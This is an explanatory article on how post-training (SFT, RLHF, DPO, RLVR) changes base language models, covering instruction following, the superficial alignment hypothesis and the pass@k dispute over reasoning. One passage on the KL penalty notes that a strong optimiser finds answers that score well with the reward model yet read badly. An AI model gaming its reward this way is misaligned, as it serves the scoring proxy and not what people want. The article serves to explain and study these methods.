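# Base models and RLHF-tuned models compared: creativity, instruction-following and jailbreak resistance

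## What is a base model, and how is it turned into an assistant?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in trillions of words of web pages, code, books and papers. The result is a *base model*. During post-training, developers train the same network further on example answers, people's preferences and other rewards until it behaves as an assistant. ChatGPT and Claude are such *tuned models*. People also use the name of the best-known post-training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for the whole phase, which is somewhat misleading because the phase includes other methods.

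A tuned model follows instructions where a base model would ramble. It also resists many jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. But it tends to give much the same answer each time someone asks the same question, so researchers have gone back to base models to study how tuning affects originality and the accuracy of the probabilities a model attaches to its answers.

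### Next-token prediction, sampling and temperature

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it outputs the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. Pretraining repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in the training text. Formally, it minimises the sum of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ over the tokens $x_t$ of that text, an objective with no term for helpfulness or truth.

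To generate text, a program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. This is sampling. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how strongly the draw favours the likelier tokens. The program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

$$p_i(T)=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

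At $T=1$ the model's probabilities are unchanged. The table shows an invented example in which the text so far is "The sky over the harbour was" and, for simplicity, only four words can follow (percentages are rounded).

| Next word | T = 0.6 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 63% | 50% | 38% |
| clear | 27% | 30% | 29% |
| dark | 8% | 15% | 21% |
| empty | 1% | 5% | 12% |

Many programs also apply a cut-off called top-p, which keeps only as many of the most likely tokens as it takes for their probabilities to total at least p. With p at 0.95 and the temperature at 0.6, "grey", "clear" and "dark" together pass the threshold, so "empty" can never appear. So the measured variety of a model's output depends on these settings as well as on the model.

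### What a base model does with a question

A base model continues the text it is given. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) explains that a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, since that extends the pattern. In another example from the book, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a deadline under a gambling law and some facts about the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI trained from Llama 3.1, gave Bush's name and dates of office in two sentences and stopped. Both models produced the correct name, and in this example tuning changed the output from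 a running continuation to an answer that ends once it is complete.

A user can get a base model to answer questions without further training by writing the start of a document that the answer would naturally continue. In few-shot prompting, that document begins with examples of the task. After the text "Spain: Madrid. Italy: Rome. Japan: Tokyo. France:" the most likely continuation is "Paris". The model is then likely to go on to another country, so the program has to cut off the output. The technique also works on harder problems. *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, a 398-billion-parameter base model from the US company Arcee AI, solved 80% of the grade-school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark when each prompt opened with eight worked examples.

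### The stages of tuning

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts paired with the answers they want and continue training with the same next-token loss as in pretraining. Lambert explains two differences. First, a chat template wraps each message in special marker tokens that show whose turn it is and where the turn ends, so the model learns to write the assistant's turn and then emit the closing marker. Second, the loss counts only the tokens of the answer, so the model learns to write replies rather than imitate users. Lambert's companion code trains a base model of about one billion parameters on a small set of demonstrations. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred training steps, it gives the same prompts short answers that end where they should.

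SFT shows the model one answer to copy. It gives no signal about which of two answers is better, or about what to avoid. For that, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they choose. A second network, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a numerical score that agrees with those choices. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. The Bradley-Terry model supplies the link between scores and choices:

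$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $r(x,y)$ is the score of an answer, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split among the raters. It predicts that 73% will prefer the higher-scoring answer if it leads by one point, and 88% if it leads by two. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. A higher score means that raters would probably pick that answer over the alternative, for whatever reason, so the score reflects any tastes they share as well as their judgement of quality.

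Then comes reinforcement learning proper. The model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers likelier. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big)$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over answers. $D$ is the collection of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes an average, over prompts and over the answers the model gives to them. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model: the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, normally the one that SFT produced. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two,

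$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

which is zero when they agree and grows as the trained model puts its weight on answers that the reference model found unlikely. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. Without some such penalty the training would over-optimise, because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a strong enough optimiser will find answers that score well and read badly.

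A small calculation shows how the price works. Suppose the reference model spreads its probability evenly over eight answers and the trained model gives only one of them. The divergence is $\log 8$, about 2.1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, dropping the other seven answers costs about 0.2 points of reward, so the objective prefers the single answer to the even spread as soon as that answer scores more than 0.2 above the average of the eight. (The true optimum is less crude than either option, and it bears directly on why tuned models settle on bland answers.)

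Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without generating new answers during training. For each prompt with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, it minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

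This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the reward replaced by how much likelier the answer is under the model being trained than under the reference model. Each training step widens the gap in this quantity between the chosen answer and the rejected one. DPO is far simpler to implement than reinforcement learning, and according to Lambert it dominated openly published training recipes from late 2023 through 2024.

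Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward with a program that checks the answer. A mathematics answer earns a reward only if its final number is right, and code earns one only if it passes its tests. The name dates from the Tülu 3 project in the autumn of 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous with its reasoning model R1. The reinforcement learning for R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. Developers have since devoted a much larger share of their computing to reinforcement learning.

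"RLHF-tuned" is thus a loose name for present assistants. It fits OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), which was trained with SFT on roughly 10,000 examples and then with reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, using a reward model fitted on 33,000 prompts. Tülu 3 was trained on about a million SFT examples and about a million preference pairs, then briefly with RLVR on some 10,000 prompts. By 2026 several developers, including NVIDIA and DeepSeek, were training multiple specialist models, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning, and then distilling them into one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI whose assistants went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, with no RLHF in the strict sense. The RLVR stage also had no KL penalty, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and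 Aletras, 2026). "Tuned model" is therefore the safer term. When someone reports that RLHF removed something from a model, it is worth checking whether SFT had already removed it.

### Matched pairs, and what can spoil them

The effects of tuning are easier to isolate in a matched pair, which is a base model and the tuned model its developer made from it. ChatGPT and an unrelated base model also differ in size, training data, design and age, so comparing them reveals little about tuning. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) assembled 120 matched pairs from 23 model families and tested which model in each pair better predicted real people's decisions in bargaining and other repeated games. Comparing a matched pair can still be misleading, most obviously because of the prompt.

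A base model is designed for plain text and a tuned model for its chat template, so a comparison either gives one model an unfamiliar format or adds a second difference between them. When Shapira and colleagues gave each model its own format, the base model won 213 of 235 comparisons, a ratio of 9.7 to 1. The ratio fell to 5.0 to 1 when both models got identical plain text and to 5.3 to 1 when both got the chat template. Using different formats therefore nearly doubled the base model's apparent advantage, but it still won most comparisons when the formats matched. The main prompts ended with the opening of a data record for the model to complete. With ordinary prose prompts, the base models put so little probability on the permitted answers that no comparison was possible.

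Sampling settings raise a similar dilemma. Karouzos and colleagues drew sixteen answers per prompt from each of 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0. Using the same settings for every checkpoint keeps the experiment controlled, but these settings also reduce the base model's variety, as the 0.6 column in the table above suggests. Such a study therefore probably underestimates the loss of variety that users of the two models would see.

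The third problem is harder to fix because it is in the base model itself. Most developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and tuning. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for identifying training data, defines it as further training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture while the learning rate decays. That mixture often contains instructions with their answers. The one for OLMo 2 included 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a collection of older language tasks rewritten as instructions.

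Ettinger and colleagues document the practice in unusual detail for Olmo 3. Of the 100 billion tokens in its mid-training mixture, 5.0% came from FLAN and 1.1% from the SFT data of Tülu 3, a dataset built for making assistants. Another 8% or so consisted of "thinking traces", step-by-step reasoning that other models had written. The developers included this material to prepare the model for tuning. In a full-scale trial, the base model scored higher on every group of base-model tests when the mixture included the instructions and traces. The average rose from 48.8 to 50.7 and the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7.

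The same team left the chat markers out of the instruction data and separated messages with blank lines instead. When they trained with the markers in place, the base model began to emit them in its output, which disrupted the automatic scoring and reduced the GSM8K result from 49 to 0. The model trained without markers has still been trained on over a million assistant conversations, but it shows no chat formatting that would reveal this. Other developers can reuse the data, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model mid-trained on variants of the same Olmo 3 mixture.

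All this reduces the difference that comparing a base model with its tuned version is meant to show. If a base model follows instructions fairly well or refuses a harmful request, it may not have learned to do so from ordinary text.

In its *Trinity Large* announcement, Arcee AI wrote that most base releases "have some instruction data baked in" and offered its TrueBase checkpoint as an exception. TrueBase is a snapshot of the Trinity Large training run after 10 trillion tokens, with no instruction data, taken before the learning rate came down. The finished base model from the same run, *Trinity-Large-Base*, was trained on 17 trillion tokens and went through the mid-training stages. Arcee AI also describes this model as captured before any instruction tuning, which is accurate about the procedure but doesn't specify what the data contained. VentureBeat reported that instruction data is typically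 added in the later phases of pretraining.

TrueBase has limits as a clean baseline. Even without instruction data, it may have learned from a lot of text written by other models. Arcee AI's data partner generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the 17-trillion-token dataset, largely by having models rephrase existing material. The two later phases used only 7 trillion tokens in total, so if all the synthetic text was used in training, some of it must have gone into TrueBase. Arcee AI's chat model also had 7 trillion more tokens of pretraining than TrueBase, so the proper comparison for the chat model is Trinity-Large-Base. TrueBase is most useful as a third point of comparison, for seeing what changed before tuning officially began.

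### Which base models are public

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their flagship models, tuned or untuned, so researchers take matched pairs of base and tuned models from open-weight families. The seven largest families in the collection of Shapira and colleagues were Qwen, Gemma (Google's open line), Falcon, Llama, OLMo, DeepSeek and SmolLM. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, supplied 97 of the 235 comparisons, so a quirk of Alibaba's training data could affect much of what the field believes about tuning in general.

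Open-weight developers do not always publish the base model either. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B, one of the strongest models of its size when they wrote, has no public base checkpoint. Their own release, Olmo 3, includes the training data and a checkpoint from every stage. Arcee AI has released four checkpoints of Trinity Large, the latest of which is a reasoning model, *Trinity-Large-Thinking*. Releases like these let researchers investigate at which stage a change happened, but they need to check which checkpoint each model was trained from. Karouzos and colleagues note that the SFT stage of Olmo 3's ordinary chat model started from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint. A comparison of that chat model with the base therefore includes the effects of two rounds of SFT.

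## What does tuning add in following instructions, and how much was already in the base model?

### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

OpenAI's InstructGPT project was an early large test of tuning against an untuned base model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked sets of four to nine model answers, mostly to prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's interface. OpenAI used this data to tune the models with SFT and RLHF. Contractors then compared the models on prompts from customers who had not contributed to the training data.

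Human labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they chose InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time. Some of that advantage came from how people prompted GPT-3. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for the best set of examples to put before each prompt, and with those examples GPT-3's win rate roughly doubled, from 15% to 29%, which cut InstructGPT's share to 71%. The model trained only with supervised fine-tuning landed between the prompted GPT-3 and the full InstructGPT.

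In one example of what the raters were rewarding, GPT-3 was asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, and it produced three more story requests. InstructGPT wrote the story. Over 96% of the tuning data was in English, so InstructGPT's French must have come almost entirely from pretraining, while the habit of carrying out requests transferred from English to French. Tuning the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

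The gains had a price. After reinforcement learning the models did worse than GPT-3 on several standard benchmarks: SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, HellaSwag, which tests the choice of a sensible continuation, and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an *alignment tax*. Their remedy was to mix pretraining data back in, by adding a term to the reinforcement learning objective:

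$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\log \pi(x)$$

This term rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. Adding it reduced the performance losses on every benchmark and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, with little effect on the raters' preferences. Scores on DROP, SQuAD and translation stayed below GPT-3's. Raising the KL penalty worked less well. It lowered the reward significantly, and scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to answers to the training prompts, so it does little to limit how the model changes on other kinds of text.

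IFEval, a common test for recent models, uses instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured the best IFEval score that each checkpoint of two open models could reach with help from a prompt or further fine-tuning.

| Checkpoint | IFEval, best score | GSM8K, best score |
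|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B, pretrained | 49.6% | 58.4% |
| SmolLM3 3B, tuned | 70.5% | 82.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B, random weights | 26.6% | 1.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B, pretrained | 68.5% | 67.6% |

These scores were measured after adaptation, so they show what someone could get from a base model with effort. An unadapted base model would score lower. Tuning still added 21 points on IFEval for SmolLM3, although the comparison is somewhat biased toward the tuned model because its developers had included training data for both benchmarks in the tuning mixture. The model with random weights scored 26.6%, so a score above zero doesn't necessarily show that a model can follow instructions. A model can presumably satisfy some constraints, such as a ban on commas, while writing nonsense.

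### Is it mostly style?

If a better prompt can recover part of the gain, tuning may teach the model very little and mainly select which of its styles to use. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

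If the base model can already do most of what instructions ask, a few examples should be enough to tune it. Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit and wrote most of the rest themselves, keeping the answers uniform in style and the prompts varied. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers judged LIMA at least as good as GPT-4 in 43% of cases and at least as good as DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. Both figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4, the best assistant of its day, in the other 57%. The researchers also rated 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and found that half were excellent and six did not do what the prompt required.

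Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the effect of tuning token by token. They had the tuned model answer a question, always choosing its most likely token. Then, at each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer up to that point, and checked where the tuned model's next token ranked among the base model's predictions. They called a token *unshifted* if it ranked first, *marginal* if it ranked second or third, and *shifted* if it ranked lower.

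Across 1,000 questions, an average of 77.7% of tokens were unshifted and 14.5% were marginal, which leaves 7.8% shifted. Lin and colleagues report a slightly lower shifted share, 5% to 7%, across three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. In an answer about the smallest dog breed, "Chihuahua" and the animal's weight were unshifted. The shifted tokens were mostly words such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", along with words that open a refusal, and the two models differed most near the start of an answer. *Nudging* (2024) repeated the analysis on larger models, including Llama-2-70b and Gemma-2-27b, and found that base and tuned models disagreed more often where the base model was uncertain.

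The small percentages can easily make the two models seem more alike than they are. At every position, the base model is given the tuned model's words as context, so its departures never accumulate. In a 200-token answer, 7% is 14 tokens where the base model would probably have written something else, and just one of these can turn an answer into a refusal. Ranks also hide changes in probability. A token that goes from 30% to 99% counts as unshifted if it was already the most likely, so this method can't detect a loss of variety.

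A more direct test is to prompt a base model without changing its weights. Lin and colleagues wrote a fixed prompt, called URIAL, with general instructions and three sample exchanges in the style of a polite assistant. With URIAL in front of each question, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-2-70b matched or beat their tuned versions on a set of 1,000 varied requests. The prompted GPT-3 of 2022 had fallen far short of that, so base models, prompts or both had improved considerably.

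Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, went further and trained Llama-2-7B on LIMA's answers with the prompts left blank, so that nothing in the data connected an answer to a request. In comparisons scored by a language model, this model won 43.3% of the time against a normally tuned Llama-2-7B, where 50% would mean parity. The base model won 2.4% of the time against the same tuned model.

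The base model must therefore already connect requests with their answers. Hewitt and colleagues found that it assigned a higher probability to the right answer than to another request's answer in 80.4% of cases, slightly more often than the tuned model (77.4%). It does not normally produce the right answer because other continuations, such as more questions, are likelier. Training on answers alone makes answers in general more likely, and the model's existing preference for the right answer then leads it to produce that one.

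The answers used for training need not even suit general requests. A Llama-2-7B that Hewitt and colleagues trained only on grade-school mathematics won 23.7% of comparisons on such requests, and one trained only on poems won 22.9%. Both still wrote recipes and biographies when a prompt called for them. Chess games were too different, and a model trained on them won just 2.1%. The team then used the base model without training and multiplied its probabilities by those of a small hand-written program. The program's three rules gradually raised the probability of ending the answer, penalised repetition, and adjusted the probabilities of 15 words. This version won 24.4%.

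Llama 2's pretraining data may have contained instructions, which would make these results less surprising, but outsiders cannot check. Hewitt and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments on an early OLMo model whose developers had not deliberately included instructions in its pretraining data. Training on answers alone raised its score from 4.7% to 43.7%, so instruction data in pretraining is probably not the explanation.

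### What more tuning data buys

LIMA, URIAL and the experiments of Hewitt and colleagues all depend on judges who compare answers to open-ended requests, and such judges reward style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, showed how badly this can mislead. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked mathematics problems. On GSM8K the first copy got 14.7% right and the second 46.5%. They then had GPT-4o compare the two sets of answers, using the judging prompt from LIMA. It preferred the LIMA-trained copy on 84.4% of the problems and the mathematics-trained copy on 0.24%. The judge overwhelmingly favoured the model that got fewer than a third as many answers right. (On questions that require several steps of fact-finding, the judge did side with the more accurate model.)

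Raghavendra and colleagues also trained base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on growing amounts of data for mathematics, coding, multi-step questions and instruction-following. Performance $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law, $P\propto D^{1/b}$, and showed no sign of levelling off at 1,000 examples. If $b$ were 5, each tenfold increase in data would multiply the score by about 1.6. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set of 7,500 mathematics problems.

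This is strong evidence against the claim that a handful of examples is enough to bring out everything a base model can do. It is weaker evidence that tuning creates a new capability, since more training could also make an existing one more reliable. These two explanations are hard to tell apart, partly because "knowledge", "capability" and "style" have no agreed measure.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose one. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

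$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

which is the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target when it can use the model. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a set of weight changes. The hypothesis then becomes a claim about size: for many hard tasks, a pretrained model needs only a very short program to do well. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers searched for good programs and reported upper bounds.

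At the end of the first stage of pretraining, before the mid-training that often includes instruction data, three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, was enough to raise Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. A few hundred bytes can't hold much mathematics, so the ability behind the first jump must already have been in the weights.

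But the base models needed much longer programs to reach their best scores. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits for its best GSM8K score and 25 million (about 3 megabytes) for its best IFEval score. SmolLM3's mathematics score levelled off only at 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model. After tuning, programs longer than 10,000 bits made almost no difference to either model. So tuning puts into the weights what a user of the base model would otherwise have to supply. For following exact instructions, tuning therefore adds much more than a change of tone.

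Both camps are partly right. Most of the improvement on a task can take little information to specify, but the rest takes much more, and it matters to anyone who needs a reliable assistant. The measure also leaves out the work of finding the program. A 500-byte prompt might take weeks to discover, and users of a tuned model don't have to search for it.

### Pass@k and the dispute over reasoning

The same question arises for reinforcement learning with checkable rewards (RLVR), which developers credit with much of the recent progress in mathematics and code. Does the model learn to solve problems that were beyond it, or does it only solve more reliably what it could already solve now and then? Accuracy on a single attempt rises in either case. Researchers therefore use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds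 with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems.

In a hypothetical benchmark of two problems, the base model solves the easier one in 20% of attempts and the harder one in 2%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the easier one in 90% of attempts and never solves the harder one.

| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
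| Base model | 11% | 49% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is four times as accurate on one attempt. By the ninth attempt, the base model is ahead because it can still sometimes solve the harder problem.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossing repeatedly. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning without SFT, using the same prompt and sampling settings for both. The trained versions scored higher at small $k$, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at $k=128$. Tests on code and on problems with images showed the same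 pattern, although the starting models in those tests had already been instruction-tuned.

With enough tries, a model can guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the GSM8K problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with at least one valid chain of reasoning. The trained model also solved 25, 23 of them with valid reasoning. Guessing is hardly possible in coding problems, where a program must pass a set of tests. Yue and colleagues also raised the trained model's temperature until its choices were as random as the base model's. It did slightly better but still fell short of the base model at large $k$, so lower randomness accounts for only part of the loss.

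They concluded that current RLVR makes a model sample its good solutions more often but adds no fundamentally new ones. As evidence, they found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions. With distillation, by contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1 scored above its base model at every $k$ they plotted, which is consistent with the teacher supplying solutions that the student lacked.

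It was unclear whether longer training would reverse the result, but in these experiments pass@256 fell as training continued. Yue and colleagues saw pass@1 on their training problems rise from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The table gives their results for GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same problem.

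| Benchmark and model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, base | 64.5% | 88.2% | 96.2% |
| MATH-500, after GRPO | 77.5% | 86.6% | 93.0% |
| AIME 2025, base | 7.4% | 20.9% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025, after GRPO | 10.8% | 22.6% | 46.7% |

Chen and colleagues accept the crossing but dispute what Yue and colleagues infer from it. During training, the model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate $p$ is 1/8, and pass@256 is 1 to within rounding. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can still concentrate probability on the favoured solutions. Most of the training goes to such problems. Overall pass@256 can therefore fall even while the model is learning to solve new problems, because it loses the ability to solve others faster.

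They offer two pieces of evidence. Some problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training, although a larger number went from solvable to unsolvable. And when they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. A refined version of this method, which weights training towards rarely solved problems, raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of only three problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks, pass@256 ended within half a percentage point of the base model's.

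A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it, since a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing all 256. Some of the "new" solutions may therefore have been in the base model at very low probability, as Yue and colleagues would maintain. In principle, a base model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so the dispute is partly about how rare a solution must be in the base model before producing it after tuning counts as a new ability. For practical purposes, raising a solution's probability from one in a million to one in ten surely counts as a new ability.

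*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains why the rare solutions disappear. According to the paper, the damage should fall on problems the base model rarely solves, because training can settle on a wrong approach before it has sampled a right one. In the invented benchmark, for example, the model solves the harder problem 2% of the time, so all eight attempts fail 85% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds that when every attempt at a problem fails, standard training has no successful reasoning to reinforce. It argues for a curriculum that chooses and orders problems to lead the model up to such problems. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that failed attempts can also help, since coverage improved even though their training could only lower the probability of wrong answers on problems with no successes.

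Studies of model internals have not settled how much tuning adds to the base model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that had no measurable role at the first checkpoints of reinforcement learning but a clear one by the end. Most of the stable features already existed in the base model, and training only strengthened them. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) finds that training changed the final output probabilities but not the internal representation of arithmetic errors. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns a small set of emerging features and the second concerns a single kind of representation.

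On this evidence, ordinary RLVR mostly makes existing abilities reliable, but it loses some rare solutions. Chen and colleagues used a single training set and models of about 7 billion parameters, and the runs behind frontier reasoning models are far larger, so these curves don't establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can teach.

### Can tuning make a model worse at mathematics?

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, January 2026) compared eight base models with their tuned versions, from 0.6 billion parameters to a trillion, and scored them by pass@20. On GSM8K, with no examples in the prompt, most of the tuned models did much worse than their base models. The tuned Llama 3 70B scored 32.67 points lower. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the gap almost disappeared.

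| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, 8 examples | Tuned, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.5% | 84.8% | 83.3% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.7% | 67.9% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8% | 58.2% | 95.4% | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6% | 69.9% | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9% | 67.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |

Munjal and colleagues conclude that tuned models depend on particular prompting patterns, whereas base models' reasoning is "already active" without examples. However, the two groups of models took different tests.

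The biggest difference was in sampling. For the base models, the researchers forced 20 different first tokens and let the model continue from each, which guarantees 20 distinct attempts. They sampled the tuned models 20 times at a temperature of 0.05. By the formula in the previous section, that setting raises every probability to the twentieth power before rescaling. If one token has a 60% chance and its only rival 40%, the first comes up more than 99.9% of the time. Twenty samples at this temperature are close to one answer repeated 20 times, so the comparison is nearly pass@20 for the base model against pass@1 for the tuned one. If all problems were equally hard and attempts were independent, a base model would need to be right only about 11% of the time to reach Llama 3 70B's 90.8%.

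Answer extraction also differed. A small language model extracted the first final answer from each base model's output, whatever its form. The tuned models had to write their reasoning and answer in JSON, a structured data format, which software parsed and, where necessary, repaired.

The scores suggest a problem with format. Without examples, the tuned Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 14B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 all scored between 67% and 70%, although the largest has more than a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest. The tuned Qwen3 0.6B beat them all with 84.8%. Weak arithmetic would not produce that ordering, but a shared problem with the prompt or the parsing might. Eight examples showing what a finished answer looks like would then fix the problem, which fits the recovery to about 96%.

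The choice of automatic grader affected the results on MATH-500, another benchmark in the same study. The base version of Qwen3 14B led its tuned version by 10.8 points under one grader and by 0.8 under another. For Kimi K2, which version led depended on the grader.

Munjal and colleagues also report results on MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations. With a prompt to think step by step and no examples, the base models outscored their tuned versions in six of the eight pairs, by 6.78 points for Llama 3 70B and 6.11 for Kimi K2. The same differences in sampling and extraction apply here, and some of the published scores are identical for different models. The base versions of SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B, which come from different developers, have the same scores to two decimal places in six of the seven categories. All the scores listed for the base Qwen3 8B with no examples are also listed for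 the base Qwen3 0.6B with one example. Separate experiments are very unlikely to produce such matches, so the MedCalc numbers need checking before anyone relies on them.

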